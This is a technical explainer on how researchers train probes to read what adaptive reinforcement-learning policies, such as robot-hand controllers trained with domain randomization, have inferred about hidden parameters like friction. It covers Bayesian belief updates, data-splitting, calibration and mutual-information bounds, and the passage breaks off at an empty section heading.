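# Probing the memory of adaptive policies for beliefs about their environment

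## Adaptive policies, beliefs and probes

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that determines an agent's actions from its observations. The rule is usually a neural network trained over many trials to earn more reward. An adaptive policy also has a memory, and it changes its behaviour within a single trial, or episode, as it learns about its environment, even though its weights no longer change. To find out what such a policy has learned partway through an episode, researchers often use a probe, a much smaller model trained to predict this from the policy's internal activations.

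A robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's cube shows why a policy's memory might contain beliefs about its environment. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained the hand's controller entirely in simulation. The cube's size varied between episodes, and by the end of training its width could be anywhere from 49 to 66 millimetres. The controller received noisy measurements of where the fingertips and the cube were and how far the cube was from its goal, but not the cube's size. A wider cube needs a wider grasp, so the size affects almost every movement, and the controller could infer it only from what happened when the fingers moved.

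### Training in many environments at once

Simulators get the physics of contact somewhat wrong, and policies tend to exploit the errors. A common remedy is domain randomization, which means training the policy in many simulated environments with randomly drawn physical or visual settings, in the hope that the real world falls within their range. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) did this in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* for a robot arm that pushes a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 parameters, including the puck's mass (0.1 to 0.4 kg), its friction (0.1 to 5) and the damping of each joint in the arm. Most of these stayed constant for a whole episode. The time between actions varied at every step, but the rate that governed this variation also stayed constant within an episode. The constant quantities count as environment parameters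 here because a policy can accumulate evidence about them in its memory.

A policy without memory handles this variety badly. It chooses an action from the current observation alone, so if a small cube and a large cube produce the same observation, they get the same response. Training then favours the response that does best on average over all the cubes that could have produced that observation. The current observation may narrow down the possibilities, since fingertips resting on opposite faces of a cube provide some information about its width. The policy still has to compromise on whatever remains uncertain. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) notes that randomization can make walking robots overly conservative for this sort of reason, so that they give up peak performance to stay safe across the range.

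If the environments vary enough, there may be no compromise policy that works acceptably in all of them. OpenAI's announcement of its cube project, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), hypothesizes that no single robust policy works under all the randomizations, and that a finite network cannot memorize a separate solution for each environment. The network would therefore have to learn a procedure for identifying which environment it is in.

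Peng and colleagues measured how much memory improves a policy's performance. A recurrent policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials on the real arm. A memoryless network with the same randomized training succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and one that saw the last eight states and actions succeeded in 70% of 20. A memoryless network trained without randomization never succeeded in 10 trials. The last result is decisive, but the 22-point gap between the recurrent policy and the memoryless one trained with randomization is weaker evidence, because with so few trials it is only about one and a half times its standard error. In simulation, over 100 episodes each, the recurrent policy succeeded in 91% and the memoryless one in 83%.

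The theoretical case for memory is stronger. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) compares the best possible history-dependent policy for a randomized simulator with a policy that knows the real environment from the start. If the simulator offers a finite set of environments, the real one is among them, and the agent can always get from any state to any other in reasonable time, then the reward lost by not knowing the environment grows at most roughly with the square root of the episode's length, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero. If the environments also differ clearly from one another, the total loss grows only with a power of the logarithm of the length. Without memory, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the length, because the policy keeps making the same compromise between environments. These results describe the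 optimal policy, and a trained network may fall well short of it.

### The hidden parameter

The formal version begins with a Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition function that gives the probability of the next state s′, and a reward. The next state depends only on the current state and action. To represent domain randomization, let each episode begin by drawing a parameter θ from a distribution p(θ), and let the transition function depend on it:

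T(s′ | s, a, θ), with θ constant until the episode ends.

*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) introduced this model with the example of an agent that swings bats of different weights and lengths. There, θ affects only the dynamics. In *Ada-Diffuser* (2026), θ can also change the rewards, so the model covers hidden goals. Chen and colleagues call essentially the same model a latent MDP.

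If the agent knew θ, it would face an ordinary MDP and would need no memory. Because it does not know θ, the full state is the pair (s, θ), and the agent sees only s. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for acting on incomplete information. This POMDP is easier in one respect, because θ never changes and the agent only has to identify it, not track it. If the sensors are also noisy, as they are for the robot hand, part of s is hidden too, and the agent has to estimate both that part and θ.

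A single observation often contains no information about θ. The 2026 paper *What Can Latent World Models Know?* uses a simulated arena called PokeWorld, where a finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and stiffness don't affect how it looks. Drag determines how quickly a gliding object slows down, regardless of its mass. Mass affects how much the object's velocity changes when the finger hits it. An agent that only watched the object glide could therefore learn the drag precisely but nothing about the mass. Because what a memory can contain depends on what the policy has done so far, studies that record memory states have to take the policy's past actions into account.

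### The belief and its update

The belief is the probability distribution over the hidden parameter given everything the agent has observed and done:

b(θ) = p(θ | history).

At the start of an episode it equals the training distribution p(θ). After the agent takes action a in state s and lands in s′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(θ) = T(s′ | s, a, θ) · b(θ) / Σ T(s′ | s, a, θ*) · b(θ*),

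where the sum runs over all possible values θ* (an integral, if θ is continuous). Each value of θ gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted what happened. If rewards also depend on θ, the probability of the observed reward enters as another factor. The policy's own action probabilities do not appear. They depend on the history and not directly on θ, so they are the same for every candidate value and cancel.

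A statistic is any function of the history, and it is sufficient if it keeps all the information in the history that is needed to infer the hidden quantity. The belief is trivially sufficient for inferring θ. Together with the current state, it is also sufficient for acting well. The probability of the next state after an action is the average of T(s′ | s, a, θ) over b(θ), so the history affects it only through s and b. The same holds for the expected reward. The next belief depends only on s, b, a and s′, as the update rule shows. Two histories that end in the same state with the same belief therefore have the same prospects under any future course of action, so the same action is best after both. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) states the general result for POMDPs.

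An agent needs more than the single most probable value. When it is unsure, it may do best to gather information first, and a point estimate does not record how unsure it is. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a small grid in which the goal is hidden. An agent that acts on the whole belief systematically searches the cells where the goal could still be. An agent that repeatedly samples one possible goal and walks straight to it keeps crossing ground it has already covered. From the second episode on, the first agent matched a policy that knew the goal, while the sampling agent took six episodes to do so. The belief-based agent explores only as far as exploring improves its expected return, and researchers call its policy Bayes-optimal.

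The belief is enough for acting well, but a policy can often act well with less information. In Doshi-Velez and Konidaris's cart-and-pole task, the pole's mass and length change the dynamics but not the best action, which is always to move the cart in the direction the pole is falling. A perfect policy for that task therefore doesn't need to store the mass.

### Two friction values

Suppose an object has either low or high friction, each with probability one half. Before every lift, the hand gives the object a small nudge, which slips with probability 0.8 under low friction and 0.3 under high. After one slip, the belief in low friction is

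(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

After a second slip it is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09) ≈ 0.88.

In this example, the hand must also choose between two grips. A firm grip earns 1 under low friction and 0.4 under high friction, where it wastes effort. A light grip earns 0 under low friction and 1 under high friction. By the time the hand picks a grip, the slip is over and the current observation contains no information about it.

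| Nudges so far | Belief in low friction | Expected reward, firm grip | Expected reward, light grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| slip | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| slip, slip | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| slip, hold | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| hold | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

A policy without memory is limited to the first row, gripping firmly every time and averaging 0.70. A policy that remembers the nudges will eventually settle on the right grip and earn close to 1 per lift.

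The order of the nudges doesn't matter, so the number of slips and the number of holds form a sufficient statistic. The belief is even simpler to track in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Each slip adds ln(0.8/0.3) ≈ 0.98 to the log-odds of low friction and each hold subtracts about 1.25, so a single running total is enough to represent the entire belief.

To choose a grip right now, the policy needs even less information, only whether the belief in low friction is above 0.375, the point at which the two grips are equally good. But a memory that kept only this yes or no could not update properly. One slip and three slips both call for a firm grip. If two holds follow, though, the belief falls to 0.18 after one slip and only to 0.61 after three, so the hand should switch to the light grip in the first case and keep the firm grip in the second.

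### How networks carry history forward

Designers do not program this arithmetic into adaptive policies. Computing the exact belief requires the transition probabilities, which the policy does not have, and planning with it is intractable for all but the smallest problems, as Zintgraf and colleagues point out. The usual approach is to give the network some form of memory and train it on reward, so that it learns what to store. Peng and colleagues describe this as system identification (estimating a system's physical parameters from its motion) embedded implicitly in the policy.

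A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network, meaning that it processes one time step at a time and passes a fixed-size set of numbers on to the next. These numbers form two vectors, the cell state and the hidden state. At each step the network computes "gates", numbers between 0 and 1, from the new input and the previous hidden state. One gate sets how much of each entry in the cell state to keep, another how much new content to add, and a third how much of the result to output as the hidden state, which the rest of the policy uses. The friction example would need one cell entry, with its keep gate near 1 and additions in the ratio of 0.98 to −1.25. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, point out that the new hidden state and the new belief are each a function of their old value, the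 last action and the new observation. This makes it possible for a recurrent network to compute a belief, but does not show that training leads it to do so.

A transformer's context holds a sequence of tokens that stand for past observations, actions and often rewards, and the transformer has no state that it overwrites. At each layer, an operation called attention gives the newest token a weighted average of information from the earlier ones, with weights that depend on their content. The memory state consists of the activations of all the context tokens at every layer. Evidence about friction can remain spread across fifty tokens until it is needed, and the network may compute its estimate afresh at each step instead of maintaining a total. Once the context is full, the oldest tokens usually drop out, along with their evidence. In-context reinforcement learning, in which a model improves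 at a new task from the experience in its context without weight updates, commonly relies on this kind of memory.

Some adaptive policies are designed with an explicit representation of the belief. VariBAD trains an encoder to output an approximate posterior over environments, which the policy takes as input. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses one vector for both a policy and a model that predicts the outcomes of actions. When a robot lifts an uneven bar and the bar tilts unexpectedly, gradient descent on the prediction error adjusts the vector while all network weights stay frozen, and this changes the policy's next grasp. A plain LSTM or transformer policy has no component designed to hold the belief, so a researcher has to look for it.

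### What a probe is

A probe is a small model trained to predict an environment parameter θ from a policy's memory state m. The researcher runs the finished policy in many environments, records m at chosen times along with the true θ, which the simulator provides, and fits a function from m to θ. The simplest probe is a linear map, θ̂ = w·m + c, or logistic regression if θ is categorical. Training the probe does not change the policy, so it cannot add information to the memory. But the probe can do some computing of its own, and the more powerful it is, the harder it is to tell whether the policy or the probe worked out the answer.

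However good the policy is, the history also limits the probe's accuracy. The memory is a function of the history, so it can't contain more information about θ than the history does. In the friction example, the best possible guess is right 75% of the time after one nudge and 77.5% after two, so a probe that scores 75% after one nudge is as accurate as any probe can be.

A probe can also have low accuracy on a policy that adapts well. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that a learned summary of history can encode how behaviour should change without having to recover friction or payload accurately. For example, a policy might store something like "push harder" for both a heavy object and a rough table. A probe for mass would then do poorly even if the policy adapted well to mass.

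### Three questions about a policy's memory

The parameter is decodable if a probe can predict it better than suitable controls in environments the probe was not trained on. The controls matter because a probe might succeed by using the current observation, or some incidental feature of how the policy moves, rather than an accumulated estimate.

A quantity can be stored in memory without influencing the policy's behaviour. Evidence that the policy uses it comes from interventions, experiments that edit, erase, swap or reset the memory and measure the change in behaviour. In the friction example, one would copy the memory from an episode with two slips into one where the object has not slipped. If the policy uses its estimate of friction, the hand should switch to the firm grip.

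A policy could use its friction estimate without a world model or planning, through a learned habit that links low friction to a firm grip. A world model is an internal model that predicts what follows from actions, including actions not taken, so the policy would also need to represent what a light grip would have done. Planning means choosing an action by evaluating the future states that candidate actions lead to, so the policy would need to compare the outcomes of the two grips and choose on that basis.

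### Behaviour outside the training range

The answers matter most in conditions that training did not cover. Bao and colleagues observe that learned policies are typically robust only within their training conditions, while real robots heat up, wear down and carry new loads. The guarantees of Chen and colleagues have the same limit, since they assume that the real environment is one of the simulated ones. When the simulator has infinitely many environments, their bound gets worse as the chance of drawing one close to the real environment falls.

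Even a perfect Bayesian would go wrong predictably if the true value of θ had zero prior probability, because no evidence can raise that probability above zero. Suppose the object in the friction example is far more slippery than anything in training and slips on 95% of nudges. The log-odds of low friction then rise by about 0.87 per nudge on average, and after ten nudges the belief in low friction is above 0.999. The policy is nearly certain, wrongly, that the slip rate is 0.8 and grips as it would for that rate, which may be too lightly. If the true slip rate is about 0.56, the evidence balances out on average and the belief wanders without settling, so the hand may keep switching between grips.

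How a policy behaves on a surface with friction outside its training range depends on how it uses its friction estimate. If friction is decodable but the policy doesn't use it, the probe's reading will track the new surface while the behaviour stays the same. If the policy has learned a habit of linking the estimate to a grip, the hand will probably grip as it did at the nearest edge of the training range. If the policy plans with an accurate world model, it might find a grip it never needed in training, provided the model still predicts well there.

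Success rates alone rarely show whether a policy has adapted to its environment or learned one behavior that works in most environments. Peng and colleagues attached a packet of chips to the bottom of their puck, which lowered its friction and changed how it made contact with the table. The recurrent policy still succeeded in 91% of trials, about as often as before. It may have identified the new friction and adjusted, or it may have learned a way of pushing that works at most friction values.

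## Recording memory states and training a probe

### Choosing the parameter

A researcher probing what a policy has inferred should start with an environment parameter that varied during training. If every cube in the simulator had weighed 90 grams, the policy would have gained nothing by estimating mass. Varying the mass only for the probing study would also put the network in situations it never trained on, where its memory states might mean little. Akkaya and colleagues picked four quantities they had randomized in training: the cube's size, its mass, gravity and the length of the simulator's time step. They drew new values for each uniformly from the range reached by the end of training.

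The parameter also has to be identifiable, which means that different values lead to different experiences. Suppose a hand pushes a box slowly across a table at constant speed. The force this takes is

F = μmg,

where μ is the friction coefficient, m the mass and g gravity. A 1 kg box with friction 0.4 and a 2 kg box with friction 0.2 need the same force, so slow pushing can never distinguish them. Only the product μm shows in the motion. If the hand shoves the box and lets go, however, the box slows down at a rate of μg, which does not depend on mass, and the 2 kg box glides further from the same starting speed.

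The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the probability of the observed motion responds to small changes in the parameters, and each of its eigenvalues gives the information available along one direction in parameter space. In the slow-pushing example, raising the mass by 1% while lowering the friction by 1% leaves the motion unchanged, so that direction has an eigenvalue of zero. By the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of an unbiased estimate is at least the inverse of the information, so no method can estimate the two values separately from this kind of data. *Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a ridge of this kind for mass and friction in a simulated box-pushing task. For a simulated humanoid robot with 119 physical parameters, its method kept only 16 as identifiable, and those 16 accounted for 53% of the error in predicting the robot's motion. A researcher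 who chose parameters from such a list by name would probably pick several that no policy could estimate.

Confounding is easy to miss because a probe can score above chance on a parameter that the memory does not store separately. Suppose the mass is 1 or 2 kg and the friction 0.2 or 0.4, drawn independently with equal probability. If the memory holds only their product, a probe can work out both values when the product is 0.2 or 0.8, but has to guess when it is 0.4, which happens half the time. The probe would therefore reach 75% accuracy on mass, and the same on friction. Probing for the product as well would expose the problem, since that probe would be right every time. It also helps to draw the parameters independently when recording, because if large boxes tend to be heavy, a probe for mass may succeed by reading size.

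The policy's actions also limit what its memory can contain. A hand that lifts a box by its handle and never pushes it learns nothing about the friction of the underside. Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019), in *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*, argue that random actions may not reveal much about an environment, and that a policy that is good at its task may not be good at finding out about its surroundings. They trained a separate policy only to gather information, and rewarded it for how much its short trajectory improved another network's predictions of the next state. An adaptive policy trained on task reward has no such incentive. If a probe for friction fails, the researcher can train a decoder on the full record of observations and actions. If this decoder fails too, the policy probably never gathered the information.

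### Recording the memory

After choosing the parameter, the researcher decides which activations to save. In an LSTM, the rest of the policy receives the hidden state h, a gated copy of the cell state c given by h = o × tanh(c), where o is the output gate. If a probe can predict friction from c but not from h, the network is storing information about friction without passing it on at that step.

Akkaya and colleagues used the sum z = h + c as the probe's input, which halves the number of inputs compared with concatenating the two vectors. But the output gate depends on the current observation, so the sum mixes stored content with information about the present moment, and a probe cannot fully separate them. Concatenation keeps all the information in both vectors. Running the probe on h, on c and on both shows where the information is.

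Probing a transformer requires choosing a layer and token position. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, recorded every layer of a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, averaged the activations over all tokens, and fitted a linear probe to each layer. They trained the probes to predict how much of the task remained, which nearly every token might reflect. Evidence about friction may be in a single token from the moment an object slipped, and averaging would dilute it. For an adaptive policy, a better starting point is to probe the token from which the network computes its next action, at every layer.

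Probing a transformer policy's entire context would tell the researcher very little about what the policy believes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a language model's representations of a sentence contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, provided that no two sentences get the same representation. The same reasoning applies to a policy's full context and the history it encodes, so a powerful enough probe could work out the friction from the stored observations even if the policy never did.

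The choice of time steps determines whether a study can show learning within an episode. Akkaya and colleagues recorded at steps 1, 30, 60 and 120, which correspond to 0.08, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 seconds. At step 1 the policy has had almost no experience, so a probe that succeeds there is using something other than accumulated evidence. They fitted a separate probe for each time step. A single probe for all steps would also test whether the network stores the parameter in the same format throughout, but a low score could then mean either that the format changed or that the information was missing.

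Episodes that end early can bias the later recordings. If the hand tends to drop slippery objects, few of them will be left at step 120, and a probe can do well there by always guessing high friction. Akkaya and colleagues guarded against a similar problem when timing cube flips by counting only trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise, the hard environments would have dropped out, and even a policy that could not adapt would have seemed to improve. Researchers training a probe can keep only the environments that last until the final recording, or recompute the chance level at each step from those that remain.

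Recording only at successful moments is another form of selection. Li and colleagues tested whether the belief vector in their robot policy encodes an uneven bar's centre of mass. They ran 800 trajectories per task, excluded those that failed and those that succeeded on the first attempt, and recorded the vector at the successful action. The probe's predictions explained 98% of the variance in the centre of mass for lifting (621 trajectories) and 97% for pushing (630 trajectories). But a successful lift depends on gripping near the centre of mass, so these recordings come from the moments when the vector was most likely to be accurate. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the vector during failed attempts. Their second test is more useful for this because they decoded the position after each attempt in real-world trials. The estimates began at a common value and moved towards the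 true one.

### Splitting the data by environment

Every memory state from one episode has the same label, and neighbouring states are nearly identical. Suppose a researcher records 120 steps in each of 2,000 environments and sets aside a random tenth of the 240,000 memory states for testing. Almost every test state will have close neighbours from the same episode in the training data. A probe could identify the episode from an incidental feature, such as where the cube started, and return the label from training. Its test score could be nearly perfect even if the memory contained nothing about the parameter.

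All the data from an environment has to go into either the training set or the test set. Akkaya and colleagues tested on a new set of environments with newly drawn values. Li and colleagues used one memory state per trajectory and five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the trajectories serves once as the test set. Most studies also need a third group of environments for choosing the probe's settings, because choosing them on the test set inflates the final score.

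The precision of the result depends more on the number of environments than on the number of recorded states. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) trained probes on 50,000 recorded states and tested them on 5,000, which suits quantities that change from step to step, such as position. For a parameter that stays fixed during an episode, 50,000 states from 500 episodes give only 500 different values to learn from. Error bars should come from resampling environments, because resampling time steps would make them much too narrow.

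### Choosing the probe

The three common kinds of probe are linear probes, small neural networks with one or two hidden layers, and sparse linear probes, which may use only a few of the activations.

| Probe | What success supports | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A weighted sum of activations predicts the parameter, so a later layer of the policy could read it easily | The memory may hold the parameter in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract |
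| Small nonlinear network | The activations contain information about the parameter | The parameter may be absent, or the probe may need more data |
| Sparse linear | A few units are enough to predict the parameter | The information may be spread over many units |

Linear and nonlinear probes can rank the same networks differently, so a study's conclusion can depend on which kind it reports. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) compares two world models on a task in which an agent pushes a block. Linear probes estimated the block's angle better from the older model, but small nonlinear probes estimated all three quantities, including the angle, better from the newer one. In one environment in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, a change to the training made positions harder to decode with a linear probe but easier to decode with a nonlinear one.

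Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Many favour simple probes, because a complex one might learn the task by itself. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the best-performing probe available, since it gives the closest estimate of how much information the representation contains. Both kinds of probe are useful for studying a policy's memory. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a probe's loss on test data as an estimate of the information that one family of probes can extract. A linear probe's loss then estimates how much information the policy could easily extract from its memory, and a nonlinear probe's loss better estimates the total amount there.

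This distinction also helps in comparing layers. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, probed a 24-layer speech model for the word being spoken, and linear probes did best in the middle layers. Processing cannot create information about the word, so the middle layers could not have contained more of it than the earlier ones, but they had it in a form that a linear probe could use more easily. This argument does not always hold when the researcher probes a single token in a transformer policy. Attention can bring in evidence from other tokens, so the information at that position may increase from one layer to the next.

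A sparse probe helps locate the information. One common method penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which drives most of them to zero. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the practice of finding individual neurons from probe weights to work from 2019. Sparse probes suit LSTMs because a single cell entry can keep a running total, like the log-odds in the two-friction example. If a probe on a single entry does almost as well as a probe on all of them, that entry is a good candidate for an intervention. When several units carry the same signal, however, which of them the probe uses is fairly arbitrary.

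Any probe can overfit when environments are scarce. With 1,200 training environments and several hundred activations, even a linear probe needs a penalty on large weights (ridge regression for a numerical target), and the researcher should choose the penalty's strength using the validation environments.

### Predicting a number or a bin

A probe can predict the parameter's value directly or assign a probability to each of several bins. Akkaya and colleagues used bins. They first classified each parameter as above or below its average, then divided the range of cube sizes into eight equal bins.

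Binary labels are easy to learn, but they give little information about precision, and the threshold needs to split the data evenly. Akkaya and colleagues give an average mass of 78 grams and a range of 23 to 179 grams for the block that the hand had to reorient in a simpler task. If the masses are uniform over that range, about 65% of them are above 78 grams, so a probe that always answered "above" would be right about 65% of the time. Splitting at the median avoids this.

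The usual score for numerical predictions is R², the share of the variance that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of θ).

An R² of 1 means the probe's predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average. R² can be negative on new environments. It depends on the parameter's range as well as the size of the errors. If a probe's typical error for cube width is 1 mm, R² is about 0.96 when widths run uniformly from 49 to 66 mm and about 0.52 when they run from 55 to 60 mm. Comparing R² between studies with different ranges is therefore misleading.

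Regression also reduces the memory's content to a single estimate. If the history leaves two friction values equally likely, the best numerical prediction lies between them, where the true value cannot be. A probe with bins can assign half the probability to each. But it ignores differences within a bin, and more bins require more data.

### From accuracy to bits

Accuracy is easy to understand, but it depends only on whether the probe's top guess is right. In the two-friction example, a second nudge raises the best possible accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. The information about friction rises much more, from 0.19 to 0.34 bits, because two slips in a row leave far less uncertainty than one does. Choi and colleagues derived limits on how far accuracy and information can diverge. A probe with 60% accuracy on eight equally likely bins can give an information estimate as high as 2.6 bits,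 or below zero if it assigns very high probability to its wrong answers.

The information measure starts from the entropy of the parameter, which is the uncertainty before the policy has seen anything:

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ).

With eight equally likely bins, this is 3 bits. The conditional entropy H(θ | m) is the average uncertainty that remains once the memory state m is known. The mutual information is the difference between the two:

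I(θ; m) = H(θ) − H(θ | m).

Nobody can compute H(θ | m) directly, because the true probabilities p(θ | m) are unknown. The probe supplies approximate probabilities q(θ | m), and its cross-entropy is the average number of bits of surprise at the true answer:

CE = E[−log₂ q(θ | m)].

Subtracting the conditional entropy from the cross-entropy gives

CE − H(θ | m) = E[log₂ ( p(θ | m) / q(θ | m) )].

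The right-hand side is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the probe is exactly right. So CE is at least H(θ | m), and it follows that

I(θ; m) ≥ H(θ) − CE.

Pimentel and colleagues give this derivation for language models. A better probe tightens the bound, and a poor one only makes the estimate too low. The bound holds for the probe's expected loss on new environments, so the researcher has to compute CE on test data. A probe that has memorized its training labels can have a CE near zero on them and still reveal nothing about the memory. If the bound is negative on test data, the probe does worse than the prior probabilities, and the researcher has not shown that the memory contains any information about the environment.

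The R² of a regression probe can also give a lower bound on how much information the memory state holds about the parameter. If the parameter is normally distributed, the bound is −½ log₂(1 − R²) bits, which is one bit for an R² of 0.75 and about two for an R² of 0.94. If the parameter is uniformly distributed, the bound is about a quarter of a bit lower.

### Calibration and the probe's own entropy

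The entropy of the probe's output cannot replace the cross-entropy, because it is calculated without the true value of the parameter. It measures how confident the probe is, but not whether that confidence is justified. A probe that spreads its probability over few bins is therefore not enough to show that the memory contains a lot of information.

Suppose a probe with eight bins always gives 90% to one bin and divides the other 10% equally among the rest. Its output entropy is 0.75 bits, which suggests that it has recovered 2.25 of the 3 bits. If the top bin is right only half the time, the cross-entropy is 3.14 bits and the bound is slightly below zero. If the probe gave the same top bins 50% instead, the cross-entropy would fall to 2.4 bits and the bound would rise to 0.6 bits.

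The shortcut is valid if the probe is calibrated, meaning that outcomes it gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. *Set Learning for Accurate and Calibrated Models* (2023) proves that the expected cross-entropy of a perfectly calibrated predictor equals its output entropy. For averages, it is enough that the probe's average output entropy matches its average log loss, a condition that *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calls entropy calibration. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) notes that a classifier can be calibrated however well or badly it performs. For example, a probe that always returned the prior probabilities would be calibrated.

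The most common remedy for a miscalibrated probe is temperature scaling, which divides all the probe's scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities. The researcher chooses the constant that minimizes the cross-entropy on the validation environments, where the average output entropy then equals the cross-entropy. The usual check is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies. Its value can depend on how the researcher groups the predictions, as *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) notes, so it is better as a check than as a result to report.

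Akkaya and colleagues' best-known figure plots the output entropy of an eight-bin probe for cube size, from which they reported an information gain of about 0.9 bits in under five seconds. They trained the probe only on memory states from 4.8 seconds into the episode but also applied it at other times, when it is less likely to be well calibrated. The entropy levelled off at 2.0 bits, and they concluded that the policy stores only as much information as it needs. The probe may instead have been unable to read the rest, or the policy's movements may have revealed no more. Their accuracy tests compare predictions with true sizes in new environments, so the evidence that the memory contains cube size is solid. The figure of 0.9 bits is much less certain because it relies on the probe's output entropy. Cross-entropy on test data would have given a lower bound on the information gain.

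### Estimating mutual information with a neural network

Bins work poorly when the target has many dimensions, as a map or a full belief does. Researchers can then train a network, called a critic, that gives a score T(θ, m) to any pairing of a parameter value with a memory state. For any critic,

I(θ; m) ≥ E[T(θ, m)] over true pairs − ln E[e^T(θ, m)] over shuffled pairs,

with the result in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). True pairs come from the same environment, and shuffled pairs combine a parameter from one environment with a memory from another. Training raises the right-hand side as far as possible. *ML-PWS* (2025) gives the best possible critic, which is the logarithm of how much more likely a pair is than it would be if θ and m were independent. The estimator known as MINE uses this formula directly. Because it takes the logarithm of an average over a finite sample, it tends to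 come out too high.

Another estimator, InfoNCE, scores how well the critic picks out the true partner from a batch of alternatives. Choi and colleagues show that an ordinary linear classification probe is a special case of this method, so training a probe on bins already estimates mutual information.

InfoNCE's estimate of mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of its batch size. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) found that it levelled off near 7 bits when the true value was 8. The SMILE estimator has no such ceiling, but it greatly overestimated the information after too much training. The same paper reports reliable estimates in high-dimensional data when the shared information has few dimensions. This is encouraging for probing, since a single friction coefficient has only one dimension.

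The results can also depend heavily on the sample and the random seed. In a simple test with correlated normal variables in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026), InfoNCE's error fell from 0.064 with 100 training samples to below 0.0001 with 3,162, while MINE's stayed near 0.02. *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026) audited estimates from protein language models and found that InfoNCE results changed sign between random seeds. For one parameter divided into a few bins, the cross-entropy bound is simpler and safer. Neural estimators are worth using for larger targets, as when Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst compared the memory of recurrent Q-learners with the full belief.

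### A worked example

Suppose a simulated hand picks up boxes using a 64-unit LSTM trained with friction randomized between 0.2 and 1.0. The hand nudges almost every box before lifting it, so friction affects the observations it receives.

The researcher divides the friction range into eight equal bins and creates 2,000 new environments, 250 per bin, with mass and size drawn independently of friction. The policy runs for one episode in each environment. The researcher saves h and c, together 128 numbers, at steps 1, 30, 60 and 120, and every episode lasts at least 120 steps. The researcher uses 1,200 environments for training, 400 for validation and 400 for testing, with the bins equally represented in each group. For each of these steps, the researcher fits a linear probe with eight outputs and uses the validation environments to choose the penalty on large weights.

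At step 60, the probe's test cross-entropy is 2.3 bits, while its output entropy is only 1.6 bits. The probe is overconfident, and the shortcut would credit the memory with 1.4 bits. After temperature scaling on the validation environments, the test cross-entropy and the output entropy are both 2.1 bits. With eight equally likely bins, H(θ) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so

I(θ; m) ≥ 3 − 2.1 = 0.9 bits.

An uncertainty of 2.1 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 4.3 equally likely bins, down from the eight the policy started with. This is a reduction of 0.9 bits from the initial 3. The losses in the 400 test environments have a standard deviation of 1.2 bits, so the standard error is 1.2 / √400 = 0.06 bits, and a 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 0.8 to 1.0 bits. The probe's top guess is right 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

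| Step | Test cross-entropy (bits) | Lower bound on information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.02 | −0.02 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 120 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The result at step 1 is expected, since the hand has not yet nudged a box. The gain after step 60 may be small because the hand has stopped nudging boxes, because the policy has stopped updating its memory, or because the memory contains more than a linear probe can read. A nonlinear probe would help test the last explanation. Part of the 0.9 bits may also come from what the hand can sense at step 60, such as a box slipping at that moment, so the researcher still has to compare the result with a probe that sees only the current observation.

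## Ruling out results that a probe would give anyway

In the friction example, a linear probe on the LSTM's memory recovered 0.9 bits about friction at step 60. The probe could get the same score even if the memory stored no estimate of friction, for instance by detecting that the box was slipping at that moment. Controls measure how much such alternatives contribute to a score. Most involve training another probe with different inputs or labels.

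### Labels that are easy to guess

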